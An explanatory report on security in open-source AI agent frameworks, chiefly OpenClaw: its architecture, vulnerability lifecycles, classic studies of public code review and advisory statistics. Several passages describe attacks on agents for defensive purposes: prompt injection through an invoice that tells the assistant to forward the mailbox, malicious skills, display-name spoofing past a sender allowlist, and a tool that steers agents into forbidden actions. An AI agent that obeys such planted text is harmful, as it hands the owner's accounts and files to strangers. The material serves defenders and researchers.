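# Security of open-source AI agent frameworks: public review, patching and supply-chain risk

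## What an open-source agent framework is and how its flaws are found and fixed

An open-source agent framework is a program with publicly readable code that connects a language model to tools such as a command line, files, a web browser or messaging accounts. The model chooses actions but can only produce text, so the framework carries them out, for example by running a command or sending an email. Most of these projects are on the code-hosting site GitHub, where anyone can read the code, report a problem or propose a change. Only a project's maintainers can accept changes and publish releases.

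### OpenClaw and other frameworks

OpenClaw has drawn the most attention of any open-source agent framework. It is a personal assistant that people run on their own computers and talk to through WhatsApp, Telegram and similar services. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, published it in November 2025 as a weekend project. Most accounts give its first name as Clawdbot, though the earliest code went by Warelay. In late January 2026, after the AI company Anthropic raised trademark concerns, he renamed it Moltbot, and a few days later he renamed it OpenClaw.

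It then grew faster than any previous GitHub project. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*, count 60,000 new stars within four days of the last renaming and more than 360,000 in total by late April. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure attention, not installations. Over the same months, the number of contributors rose from one to more than 1,800. Li and colleagues note that the project had no steering committee or security response team in the first weeks of this growth. In February, Steinberger joined OpenAI and announced a foundation to look after the project.

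OpenClaw 2.0 came out on August 30, 2026. By the project's own count, 933 people contributed to it, 569 of them for the first time. It contained over 16,000 pull requests (proposed changes to the code), about half of all those the project had ever accepted. Before 2.0, the project had published 106 releases in 230 days, about one every two days.

Most other frameworks are kits for programmers, whereas OpenClaw is a finished assistant. LangChain, released in 2022, provides components for chaining model calls and document search. Langflow lets people build similar programs by connecting boxes on a screen. Microsoft Agent Framework is for companies that build agents in Python or .NET, and CrewAI assigns different roles to agents that work together. A flaw in a kit can spread to every product built with it, and the users of those products often don't know the kit is there.

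### One message, from chat to command

Suppose the owner of an OpenClaw assistant messages it on Telegram, asking it to find this morning's invoice in their email and file it with the others.

The message first reaches a channel adapter, the code that handles one messaging service. The adapter checks the sender against a list of permitted people, works out which conversation the message belongs to, and passes it to the Gateway (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026, *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*). The Gateway is a single long-running process that holds all the messaging connections and routes traffic between the other parts. Only programs on the same machine can reach its default address, according to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*.

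Next, the agent runtime gathers the text that the model will read. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, this includes the project's standing instructions, any installed skills, background files and settings for the particular run. The runtime adds the earlier conversation and sends everything to the model, which usually runs on the servers of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains that the model then either writes a reply or requests a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and the settings to use.

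For the invoice, the first tool call might search the mailbox and the second might run a shell command that moves the attachment into a folder. The runtime carries out each call, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a written reply, which goes back to Telegram. By default, OpenClaw stops a run that reaches 48 hours. Strands Agents' *Agent Loop* describes the same cycle of message, tool request and result in another framework.

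The shell command runs on the Gateway's machine, on another device the owner has paired with it, or in a sandbox, a walled-off environment with limited access. Under the rules in OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, a command runs only if the general policy and a list of permitted commands both allow it and, if the owner wants this step, a person approves it. But in the default setup for a single trusted owner, commands run without approval prompts, which is intentional, according to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*. The sandbox is off unless the owner turns it on.

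Outside code and text enter this path at several places. Dependencies, the outside code a program needs to run, are there from the start. The Gateway uses a library called Baileys to connect to WhatsApp and one called grammY to connect to Telegram, and such libraries commonly have dependencies of their own. Plugins run inside the Gateway process, so OpenClaw tells users to treat them as trusted code. Installing a plugin can also download more packages from npm, the public registry for JavaScript.

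A skill is an add-on of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teaches the agent a new task. The runtime includes skills when it gathers text for the model, and Suwansathit and colleagues found that it treats a loaded skill as a trusted source of instructions. Tool servers are separate programs that offer tools to an agent, usually through a common format called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The agent uses them when it makes a tool call. The model reads the servers' descriptions of their tools and the results they return, so a tool server can influence the model.

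### Why a flaw costs more here

In an ordinary program, the code determines the behavior, so an attacker who cannot change the code mostly has to find a mistake in how it handles input. In an agent framework, as Suwansathit and colleagues put it, the model's output is itself a control signal, so anyone who can influence what the model reads may be able to influence what the computer does.

Shell commands can create, edit or delete files wherever the machine or sandbox allows, and OpenClaw's *Exec tool* warns that this remains true when the separate file-editing tools are switched off. OpenClaw also keeps WhatsApp logins, keys to model accounts and transcripts of past conversations in files under one folder. *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that setup in version 2.0 begins by searching the machine for AI sign-ins and keys the owner already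 has. An attacker who takes over the framework therefore also gets access to the owner's accounts.

The weakness that sets these programs apart is prompt injection, in which someone places text where a model will read it so that the model follows instructions in the text instead of the user's. In the example above, the invoice could contain a line telling the assistant to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. The sender check at the channel adapter doesn't stop this, because the owner did ask the assistant to read the invoice. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* makes the same point about web pages, documents and pasted logs. Li and colleagues identify the dangerous combination as access to private data, exposure to outside text, and the ability to act on outside services. An assistant that can read and send email has all three. Under these conditions, a successful injection amounts to a way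 around the owner's permissions.

OpenClaw cites a 2026 contest with 272,000 attacks across 41 scenarios, in which 0.5% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models have since been superseded. The contest counted an attack as successful only if the agent did the harmful thing and also hid it from the user, so agents may follow harmful instructions more often than these rates indicate. OpenClaw also cites published success rates above 80% against leading defenses once human attackers adapt to them. The project advises users to pick a strong model and still assume that someone can manipulate it.

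OpenClaw's other defaults mostly limit who can reach it. On a normal installation, the Gateway accepts only local connections, and most channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code that the owner has to approve. OpenClaw's *Security* lists exceptions: container images (ready-made packages for running the program in isolation) accept outside connections by default, and a few workplace chat channels trust every member of the workspace. A running copy that strangers can reach over the internet is called an exposed instance, and they can try to exploit any flaw in its Gateway.

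A vulnerability is an unintended flaw that lets someone do what the software should forbid, so the number of vulnerabilities in a framework depends on what the project means to forbid. OpenClaw designs each Gateway for one owner or a team whose members trust each other. It closes reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack also gets past a policy, a login or a sandbox. This policy is defensible, since no framework can guarantee that a model will never be fooled, but it means that anyone who judges a framework by its published flaws will miss some of the risk an owner carries.

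### The life of a vulnerability

A vulnerability passes through stages, and an outsider can often recover the dates from the public record of code changes and releases.

| Stage | What happens | Who controls the date |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | A change brings the flaw into the code | The contributor and whoever reviews the change |
| Found | Someone notices the flaw | Anyone who reads or runs the code, attackers included |
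| Reported | The finder tells the maintainers | The finder |
| Fixed | The maintainers accept a change that closes the flaw | The maintainers |
| Released | The maintainers publish a version with the fix | The maintainers |
| Installed | A user moves to the fixed version | Each user separately |

The table has no row for attack because an attack can come at any time after the flaw is introduced. The risk becomes widespread once a version containing the flaw reaches users. Security people call a flaw a zero-day if attackers exploit it before a fix exists. Attacks can also start after the fix is released, because the fix shows where the old code was weak.

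The dates define three intervals. The flaw is hidden from its introduction until its discovery, the maintainers respond between the report and the release of a fix, and after the release users have to install the fix. Public review, meaning the finding and reporting of flaws by people and automated tools outside the project, mainly affects the first interval. It does little to protect users who install the fix three months late.

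A security advisory is a project's own published notice of a vulnerability, listing the affected versions and the version that fixes it. A CVE record is an entry in the public international list of disclosed vulnerabilities, with a number such as CVE-2026-25253 that everyone can use for the same flaw. Some flaws have an advisory but no CVE record, so a company that watches only CVE records may miss fixes it needs. Li and colleagues found more than 100 OpenClaw advisories in public trackers by April 2026, but only about ten CVE records. Other collections contain more advisories, up to the 470 that Suwansathit and colleagues analyzed.

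Many notices carry a severity score, usually from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score runs from 0 to 10 and combines how easily an attacker can reach the flaw, what access the attacker needs beforehand and how much damage can follow. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high, and anything above that as critical. CVE-2026-25253, which let a hostile web page use a visitor's browser to connect to the visitor's own OpenClaw, scored 8.8. A flaw with that score matters more on a machine with company credentials than on a spare laptop with none, but the basic score doesn't account for such differences between installations.

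Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately and withholds the details for a set time, often 90 days, so that the maintainers can release a fix first. OpenClaw asks finders to write to a security address and post nothing until the fix is out, and offers them credit in return. A drawback of coordinated disclosure is that users keep running the flawed version without knowing it. Open-source projects also need to take extra care, because a fix added to the public code can reveal the flaw before any release contains it.

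A recent audit shows the stages in their intended order. The security company Trail of Bits examined OpenClaw with the help of AI tools and confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, which went into private advisories. According to the project's account, summarized in ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), the maintainers fixed every issue that needed action. They put the fixes into version 2026.8.1 (the formal number of 2.0) and into 2026.7.33, a long-term version for people who want fewer changes. Version 2026.8.1 had been out for three weeks by the date of the summary, September 21, but the fixes protected only users who had installed them.

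All of this assumes an honest mistake. A typical one appears in OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities. OpenClaw's developers kept a list, by hand, of settings that the model must not change. The list fell behind as the program gained new settings, so a model manipulated by prompt injection could have changed some sensitive ones, including those that affect command execution. Until someone noticed the flaw, attackers had no head start over defenders.

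An attacker who plants malicious code knows about it from the first day, unlike an accidental flaw that someone must first discover, so the attack can begin on installation. The code may arrive as a contribution from a stranger, a malicious release of a genuine package, or a skill. Researchers have already identified more than a thousand malicious skills in OpenClaw's marketplace. Removing the code is not enough if it has already copied the owner's passwords. Installing the newest version quickly is the right response to an accidental flaw, but it also helps a malicious release spread.

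### Two claims about openness

The argument for open code is that more people can inspect it. Researchers can read a framework without asking permission, users report what breaks, and automated tools, now including AI models, can search the code for flaws at low cost. Outsiders can also propose fixes and check that the official ones work. A popular project should get more of this help than an obscure one, so its flaws should be found sooner and fixed faster.

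The case against openness rests on the same facts. Attackers can read the code and run the same tools as defenders, and they need only one flaw they can still exploit. Each fix can reveal a flaw to use against people who have not updated. Popularity raises the reward for an attack, and a project that accepts thousands of changes from strangers has to catch the harmful ones.

Both claims can be true of the same project. Which one matters more for a particular user depends on what happens after a flaw is discovered. Someone has to read the report and recognize that it matters, write a fix that works, publish it through a release process that attackers have not compromised, and get it onto the user's machine. If any of these steps fails, the user stays exposed to a flaw that other people now know about.

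## What older open-source projects show about public review

OpenClaw is barely a year old, too young to show whether outside scrutiny leaves a project with fewer flaws over time. Older open-source projects have decades of records, which researchers have used to measure how long flaws survive, whether they become rarer, and which reviewers catch them.

### Linus's law

The best-known case for public review comes from Eric Raymond, a programmer who studied how Linus Torvalds ran the development of Linux. In *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of his book *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1999), Raymond contrasts Torvalds's approach with that of small groups that debug in private for months and release a version only when it seems clean. Torvalds published unfinished versions frequently, in 1991 sometimes more than once a day, and treated his users as fellow developers. Raymond concluded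 that with enough testers and developers, someone will quickly pin down almost any problem, and someone will find the fix obvious. He summarized this as "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" and named it Linus's law.

Linus's Law depends on people using a program differently and knowing different things, so that a bug that baffles one person may be easy for another. Debuggers can also work in parallel, since they need to talk to the maintainer but hardly to each other. Torvalds accepted the idea but told Raymond that the person who finds a problem is usually not the one who understands and fixes it, and that finding it is the bigger challenge.

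Raymond's main evidence for Linus's law is that Linux worked. He argues that if the law were false, a system so complex and changed by so many people should have collapsed under its undiscovered bugs. But Linux's success is weak evidence about security. Users notice an ordinary bug when the program crashes or gives a wrong answer, whereas a vulnerability can go unnoticed in a program that works perfectly until someone tries to break in.

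Camilo, Meneely and Nagappan compared bugs with security vulnerabilities in a 2015 study of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. They examined 374,686 bugs and 703 vulnerabilities over five releases, according to the summary in *Publications*, a list of papers by software engineers at the Rochester Institute of Technology. Bugs reported before a release only weakly predicted vulnerabilities after it, and the files with the most bugs for their size were not the files with the most vulnerabilities. Millions of users will therefore uncover many of a program's bugs without uncovering its security flaws at the same rate.

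### Anderson's symmetry argument

Raymond's law also leaves out attackers, who can read the same code. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued that under a standard model of how testing removes bugs, opening the code helps attackers and defenders equally.

In the model, a program has many flaws, and each has its own small chance c of showing up in any one test. The probability that a flaw is still undiscovered after t tests is e^(−ct). This is close to 1 if the flaw needs far more than t tests to find, and close to 0 if it needs far fewer. Testing thus removes the easy flaws and leaves the hard ones. The flaws also span a huge range of difficulty, with about as many in each tenfold band as in the next. Adding up the chances of all the remaining flaws gives E, the rate at which further tests hit one:

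E ≈ K / t

K stands for the initial quality of the code, and a lower K means better code. The formula implies slow progress, because halving the failure rate takes as much additional testing as the program has already had.

Suppose closing the code makes every flaw λ times harder to find. Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature systems. At λ = 5, a flaw that took ten minutes to find takes 50. If the defenders tested with the code and only the attackers must work without it, the attackers' success rate falls to K/(λt). But if the defenders also tested without the code, their t tests found only as many flaws as t/λ tests with it would have. More flaws remain, but each is λ times harder for an attacker to find, so the two effects cancel and the rate is K/t again.

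The developers of closed software do have its code. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson argues that outside testers' effort would still soon outweigh theirs, even if λ were 100. A large company may have dozens of paid testers who can read the code, but tens of thousands of outside testers who cannot.

The result requires enough flaws for statistics to apply. The flaws must also be independent of each other, people must find them at random, and developers must fix each one as soon as someone finds it. Anderson did not think real software meets these conditions. He compares his result to a theorem in economics that all well-behaved auctions raise the same revenue. Governments that sold radio spectrum under slightly different rules raised hugely different sums, and the theorem was useful because it told economists where to look for the reasons.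 His own list of exceptions is long, and these matter most for an open-source project:

| Departure from the model | What happens | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes a new type of attack | Attackers can search open code for places where it works before the fixes are ready | Attackers, for a while |
| Users install fixes late | Each published fix points to a flaw that still works against them | Attackers |
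| Many flaws share a cause | One technique finds many flaws, but one safeguard can also block many | Either side |
| Developers expect strangers to read their code | They may write it more carefully, which lowers K | Defenders |
| Users can report problems easily | The same amount of use reveals more flaws | Defenders |
| Developers add code quickly | New flaws offset the ones that testing removes | Attackers |

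Anderson also points out that attackers have an advantage whether the code is open or closed. If a system has a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average, an attacker will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who searches for a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, and the chance that these include the attacker's is about one in a thousand. Public review can protect users only if there are few enough flaws for defenders to find a substantial share of them.

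### Do flaws run out?

Rescorla's 2004 paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?* tested whether finding flaws noticeably reduces the number left. If it does, discoveries in each version of a system should slow as that version ages. Rescorla used ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities, to study two closed operating systems, Windows NT 4.0 (111 recorded flaws) and Solaris 2.5.1 (106), and two open ones, FreeBSD 4.0 (39) and Red Hat Linux 7.0 (51). He fitted trend lines to all four and found no significant decline in any of them.

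He also grouped flaws by the year they entered the software. Of the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline in the rate of discovery. Even an analysis that exaggerated the decline gave a half-life of about two and a half years, the time it took for half the flaws to be found.

Rescorla went on to question whether researchers should publish the flaws they find at all. Publishing leads to attacks on people who have not updated, at some cost C_pub. Keeping quiet costs nothing unless an attacker finds the same flaw, which has some probability r. In that case there is a period of secret attacks, at a cost C_priv, followed by the public ones. Publishing reduces the expected harm only if

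r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If the secret attacks did as much damage as the public ones, publishing would do more good than harm only if r were above one half. When flaws are so plentiful that two people rarely find the same one, r is close to zero and publishing does more harm than good. Rescorla adds that a company with closed code may be able to include a fix in a routine update without announcing the flaw, which an open project generally can't do.

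He admitted that his data were poor. Reports often listed only recent versions of a program as affected, so many flaws looked younger than they were. For their 2006 paper *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter dated the flaws in a single system by hand. They chose OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers put security first, because they reasoned that if flaws did not become rarer there, they probably would not elsewhere. They combined the project's security page with four public databases, then searched old versions of the code for the one that introduced each flaw.

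The study covered fifteen versions from May 1998 to November 2005. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported in that time, 87 (62%) were already in the code when the study began. Old code was the source of most flaws largely because there was so much of it, with 61% of the lines in the last version unchanged since the first.

Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. One of the seven models that Ozment and Schechter tried fitted the data well. According to that model, people had found about two-thirds of the original flaws by the end of the study, and the expected rate of discovery had fallen from one every 20 days to one every 42. Even with an unusually careful team working on the system, it took at least 2.6 years for half of the original flaws to be found.

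A falling number of reports could also mean that fewer people were looking. Ozment and Schechter point out that vulnerability reports don't record how many people searched, for how long or how skillfully. Every study that relies on such reports has this problem, so the decline in OpenBSD's reports is good evidence, but not proof, that there were fewer vulnerabilities left to find.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. They traced the lines changed by each fix back to the release that introduced them. This yielded 263 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD and 1,630 in Firefox. They counted 114 OpenBSD vulnerabilities found after the earlier study ended, or about 8 a year, compared with about 20 a year before.

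In both programs, known flaws per line of code fell with almost every release. Part of that fall is an artifact, because people had two decades to find flaws in a release from 2000 but only about one year for a release from 2019. Shi and colleagues accept this for the last few releases, but the effect seems to go back further, since by their figures a tenth of OpenBSD's flaws took more than 7.3 years to fix. The drop in yearly discoveries is better evidence that the old code improved.

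The gains came from repairing existing code. The number of flaws per line of new code rose and fell between releases with no steady trend, and Shi and colleagues conclude that today's developers do not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors.

Half of Firefox's flaws lasted more than 308 days, while half of OpenBSD's lasted more than 477. Over the first nine years of each project, flaws lasted 549 days on average in Firefox and 1,227 in OpenBSD. Linus's law would predict this difference, because Firefox has far more users, pays for reports and publishes several test versions before each release. The shorter lifetimes did not make Firefox the safer program, however, because it had almost ten times as many known flaws per line of code.

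Rescorla's study comes closest of these to comparing open with closed software. Neither the open pair of systems nor the closed pair came out ahead, but he did not choose them to be matched. Anderson made a rougher comparison using figures from the early 2000s, when people reported about fifty vulnerabilities a year in each of Windows and Linux. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users, and his formula implies that this extra testing should have made it 10 to 20 times more reliable. He inferred that Linux had started with better code or got more effective testing from each user. But counts of reported flaws also depend on what each side chooses to report, so this is weak evidence for open code. Anderson suggests that a better test would be to follow a program that has split into an open version and a closed one.

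### Code that people can read and code that they do read

In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the open-source library that encrypted traffic for a large share of the world's websites. The flaw let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory, which could contain passwords and private keys. The faulty code had been in public releases for about two years. Jim Zemlin, the head of the Linux Foundation, later asked why such damaging flaws kept appearing in open code if Linus's law was true. "In these cases the eyeballs weren't really looking," he said, according to Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security*. After Heartbleed, his foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative to fund work on widely used projects that had too little support.

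OpenSSL had many users, but they didn't read its code. Red Hat, which sells open-source software, concedes in *open source web trust* that few people read the source code of the programs they rely on, that there is too much of it, and that most of those who tried couldn't do a proper security analysis. Anderson notes that volunteers also prefer to fix what annoys them, so the dull parts of a system may get less attention from them than from a hostile government. The number of people who could review a program is therefore a poor guide to how safe it is.

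Careful reading can also miss flaws. Rescorla mentions some in OpenSSH, the remote-login program, that came from the older software it was based on and that OpenSSH's own team had missed in its audits.

Meneely and Williams (2009) compared the known vulnerabilities in each file of the Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4 kernel with the history of who had changed it. They wanted to know whether having many developers makes code more secure, as Linus's law suggests, or less. Files that many developers had changed tended to have more vulnerabilities, which favors the second view. This tests Linus's law only indirectly, because the people who change a file are not the same as the people who check it.

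A 2014 study of Chromium by Meneely and colleagues examined 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities that the reviews missed. Files with more reviewers were more likely to contain a vulnerability, even after the researchers accounted for file size. But files were less likely to contain one if their reviewers had previously taken part in reviews that fixed vulnerabilities.

Difficult and important code attracts more reviewers, but also more mistakes and attackers, so the result doesn't show that extra reviewers cause flaws. It does weaken the case for using the number of reviewers as a measure of safety, and it suggests that security experience is more valuable. A maintainer who has one reviewer with security experience should probably send them the code that handles logins, permissions and commands, instead of collecting more approvals from people who have never fixed a vulnerability.

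A 2013 study on the same list traced 68 vulnerabilities in the Apache web server to the 124 changes that introduced them over 17 years. On average, these changes were more than twice as large as others. A change was also twice as likely to introduce a vulnerability when its author was new to that part of the code. Open projects depend on newcomers, so the openness that brings in reviewers also brings in this risk. All of these figures concern mistakes, not sabotage such as the xz backdoor of 2024.

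### Ten-year-old bugs in 2026

Severe flaws do not seem to be rare even in code that has been open to public review for ten years or more. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 300,000 CVE records from the past decade. From July to October 2026, people reported severe bugs at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often per month as in 2025. The increase appeared in the Linux kernel, open-source packages and Windows.

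Most of the increase in reports of old bugs followed a general surge in reports. New CVE records rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October, as AI tools for finding flaws spread. Among records that include a bug's age, the share of old bugs rose by only 6 to 9 percentage points. Most kernel records include the age, but only 2 to 3% of other records do. Few records name the tool that found the flaw, so Lbath and colleagues can't say how much of the change is due to AI.

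These bugs count against Linus's law as a description of the past, because people could have found them at any time in ten years and nobody reported them. Being old or well known is therefore not good evidence that code is free of serious flaws. But it is hard to blame openness, because the same increase in Windows shows that closed code also contained old, undiscovered bugs.

The finding is more encouraging as evidence about public review today, because the flaws existed before anyone reported them and users are better off if defenders find them first. Raymond's crowd of reviewers has also grown, helped by tools that can scan more code than any volunteer. CVE records credited 10,326 different finders in the first ten months of 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier, and 70% of the credits went to people with no earlier record.

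Lbath and colleagues take other figures to mean that code owners have gained the most from AI so far. Records that companies and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8 times, while records from third parties such as researchers and bounty programs rose 1.6 times. The comparison isn't exact, since an owner may issue a record for a flaw that an outsider found. Still, the difference weakens Anderson's reply about closed software, which relied on outside testers vastly outnumbering paid ones, because a company that can run thousands of AI reviewers on its private code needs outsiders less.

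The surge may also weaken Rescorla's case against publishing. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of secretly held flaws each year. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks. If many people run similar tools on the same code, rediscovery becomes more likely, and keeping a flaw secret protects users less than it used to.

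Old flaws show no sign so far of running out, at least in the code that Lbath and colleagues could date.

### What this means for young code

A simple calculation connects these results to a project like OpenClaw. Suppose that developers add *a* new flaws a month, and that in any month reviewers find and fix each hidden flaw with probability *p*. If there are H hidden flaws, the total changes by a − pH in a month. It stops changing when the two terms are equal, at

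H = a / p

If a project adds 20 flaws a month and each flaw has a 10% chance of being caught each month, the number of hidden flaws settles at 200. If better tools or more reviewers raise the chance to 20%, the number falls to 100. But if the project also accepts twice as many changes of the same quality, it adds 40 flaws a month and the number returns to 200, which cancels the benefit of better review.

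Once the number of undiscovered flaws is steady, reviewers find as many each month as developers add. That is 20 a month whether the monthly chance of catching each flaw is 10% or 20%. The number of security advisories, such as the 470 that researchers collected for OpenClaw, is therefore a poor measure of review quality. The age of flaws at discovery is more informative, since a flaw survives for an average of ten months at the 10% rate and five at the 20% rate. Maintainers can check whether review is working by recording when each flaw entered the code as well as when someone reported it.

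Reports also rise in a young project even when new code is no more flawed than before. Starting from zero hidden flaws, a project with the first set of numbers has 38 after two months, when reviewers find about 4 a month, and about 144 after a year, when they find about 14 a month. A sudden improvement in review also raises reports temporarily. If 200 flaws are hidden, doubling the chance of discovery raises the number found in the first month from 20 to 40, and the monthly number then gradually returns to 20 as fewer hidden flaws remain. Better review could explain the 2026 surge, although more flaws in new code would also raise the numbers.

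In the same calculation, if attackers have a 1% chance of finding each hidden flaw in a given month, they find an average of two a month when there are 200. If new tools double both attackers' and defenders' chances of finding each flaw, the number of hidden flaws eventually falls to 100 and attackers still find two a month, which illustrates Anderson's symmetry. In the first month after the tools arrive, however, there are still 200 hidden flaws, so attackers find four. Defenders benefit from shared tools only if they use them early and fix what they find.

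The calculation is too optimistic in one respect, because it treats all flaws as equally easy to find. At 10% a month, only about three flaws in a million would survive for ten years, and the 2026 records contain far more old bugs than that rate would leave. Suppose instead that half of the 20 new flaws each month are easy, with a 19% chance of being found each month, and half are hard, with a 1% chance. The average is still 10%, but the stock of undiscovered flaws grows toward about 1,050, nearly all of them hard. It takes many years to reach that level, and in the meantime the easy discoveries make review look effective.

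OpenBSD improved while most of its code stayed the same for years. By contrast, about half of OpenClaw's accepted changes arrived in version 2.0 alone, largely from first-time contributors. Public review is slow, and much of this code is too new for it to have reached. If the Apache result carries over, changes by newcomers are also more likely to contain flaws. OpenClaw's popularity should raise the chance that flaws are found, as popularity seems to have done for Firefox, but each large release adds flaws that nobody has had time to find.

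Maintainers can lower the number of new flaws by accepting fewer and smaller changes and sending the sensitive ones to reviewers with security experience. Users can choose a version that receives fixes but few new features, such as OpenClaw's long-term release. If such a version starts with 200 hidden flaws, each with a 10% chance of being found each month, and nobody adds more, about 106 would remain after six months and 56 after a year, while the version with new features would still have 200.

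## Finding flaws in agent frameworks

Most of OpenClaw's code is less than a year old, and by mid-May 2026 the project had already published 602 security advisories. In early June its repository held 16,433 JavaScript and TypeScript files, too many for anyone to read line by line. Reviewers therefore tend to start by listing the places where outside input enters. They then follow each input to the actions it can cause and test the check in between.

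### From input to action

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) drew a map of this kind for OpenClaw in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*. They marked where user input enters the program, where the program calls tools and skills, and where it contacts outside services. At each point, they asked what an attacker could control, what powerful operation came next, and which part of the code stood between the two. From the answers, they derived five checks that an agent framework needs. The cases in the table come from the advisories that they and Suwansathit and colleagues studied.

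| Where the check belongs | Question to ask | A case from OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Before text joins the model's instructions | Is the text safe to put there? | The name of a project folder went in unfiltered |
| Before a command or skill runs | Is the input safe to execute? | One approved program could launch others that nobody had approved |
| Before an action touches files or the sandbox | Does it stay within its limits? | A setting could open the host's files to the sandbox |
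| Before anything goes into a log or over the network | Could it give away a secret? | Debug logs contained the access tokens of Telegram bots |
| Before the program serves a caller | May this caller do this? | Some channels accepted incoming requests without verifying their signatures |

A flaw in OpenClaw's adapter for Nextcloud Talk, a workplace chat service, shows how the method works. The entry point is a chat message, which carries the sender's permanent account ID and display name. The adapter checks the sender against a list of permitted senders, whose messages can lead to shell commands. The reviewer asks which parts of the message a stranger can choose and finds that any Nextcloud user can change their display name. The reviewer can then test the check by naming a second account after a permitted user and sending a message. Suwansathit and colleagues found that early versions of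 OpenClaw accepted a match on either the ID or the name, so the message would have got through.

Attackers can exploit dangerous code through an input only if they can control that input. In January 2026 an AI security tool reported ten flaws in Browser-use, a framework for agents that operate a web browser. One of the supposed attacks required changing a web address that was a constant in the code. The project replied that the findings were inaccurate, according to *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026).

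*AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole procedure. The tool builds a graph of a framework's components and the calls between them, then marks suspected weaknesses and built-in safeguards. It searches the graph for paths from an entry point through a weakness to a dangerous operation. For each path, it writes a test input and leads the agent toward the operation through an ordinary-looking conversation. A path counts as a vulnerability only if the forbidden action happens. In five open-source coding agents, the tool proposed about 14 paths per agent and confirmed 63% of them, a total of 44 vulnerabilities. It took about 40 minutes per agent.

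### The OpenClaw record

Suwansathit and colleagues analyzed 470 advisories from January 31 to April 15, 2026, which arrived in three waves. A coordinated audit produced the first wave. The second began while the maintainers were still merging fixes from the first, and more researchers had joined by the third. Zhang and colleagues counted a total of 602 advisories, extending the record to May 15.

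| Period in 2026 | Days | New advisories | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 31 to February 16 | 17 | 73 | 4.3 |
| February 17 to 28 | 12 | 150 | 12.5 |
| March 1 to April 15 | 46 | 247 | 5.4 |
| April 16 to May 15 | 30 | 132 | 4.4 |

The last row is the difference between the two totals, so it is right only if both papers counted the same things. Zhang and colleagues left out advisories that the project had withdrawn. If the earlier total includes some of those, the real number for the last month is higher than 132.

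Later totals count different things. *npm openclaw Vulnerabilities*, a tracker's page on OpenClaw's npm package, lists 401 CVE records, whereas Li and colleagues found about ten in April. Attack code is publicly available for 11 of the 401, and none is in the US government's catalog of flaws confirmed to have been used in attacks.

Counts also differ because some include duplicate or unreviewed advisories. The security company Corgea lists some OpenClaw entries under the title "Duplicate Advisory", so adding up its list would count some flaws twice. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) cites a study that found GitHub had reviewed 23,563 of the 288,604 advisories in its database, or about 8%. According to the security company Socket, an unreviewed advisory doesn't trigger GitHub's automatic warnings to projects that use the affected package. Anyone who quotes a number of OpenClaw flaws should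 say what kind of record it counts and on what date.

Suwansathit and colleagues also sorted the advisories by component and compared the full set with an earlier snapshot of 190 from February.

| Component | February | April |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 40 (21.1%) | 121 (25.7%) |
| Messaging channels | 35 (18.4%) | 119 (25.3%) |
| Rules for permitted commands | 46 (24.2%) | 77 (16.4%) |
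| Tool calls | 40 (21.1%) | 69 (14.7%) |
| Sandbox | 17 (8.9%) | 39 (8.3%) |
| Plugins and skills | 7 (3.7%) | 28 (6.0%) |
| Text the model reads | 5 (2.6%) | 11 (2.3%) |
| Host system, model provider, messages between agents | 0 | 6 (1.3%) |
| Total | 190 | 470 |

Reviewers found 31 more flaws in the rules for permitted commands, but that category fell from first place to third as the counts for the Gateway and the messaging channels roughly tripled over the same weeks. Reviewers may have moved on to the Gateway after the command rules had received so much attention, so the increase doesn't mean that the Gateway got worse.

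Zhang and colleagues give severity levels for the 446 advisories whose flawed source code they could recover and scan: 12 critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low. About a third are high or critical. The share is higher, about 45%, among Suwansathit and colleagues' 121 advisories for the Gateway, with 7 critical and 47 high.

The first 73 advisories were more serious, with about two-thirds rated high or critical. Of the 24 confirmed vulnerabilities from Trail of Bits' review of OpenClaw later in the year, only 2 were rated high, 16 medium, 6 low and none critical, according to ClawBeat. The most dangerous flaws may be getting scarcer, but the evidence is only suggestive because the three groups come from different reviewers who looked in different places, and the maintainers help set the ratings.

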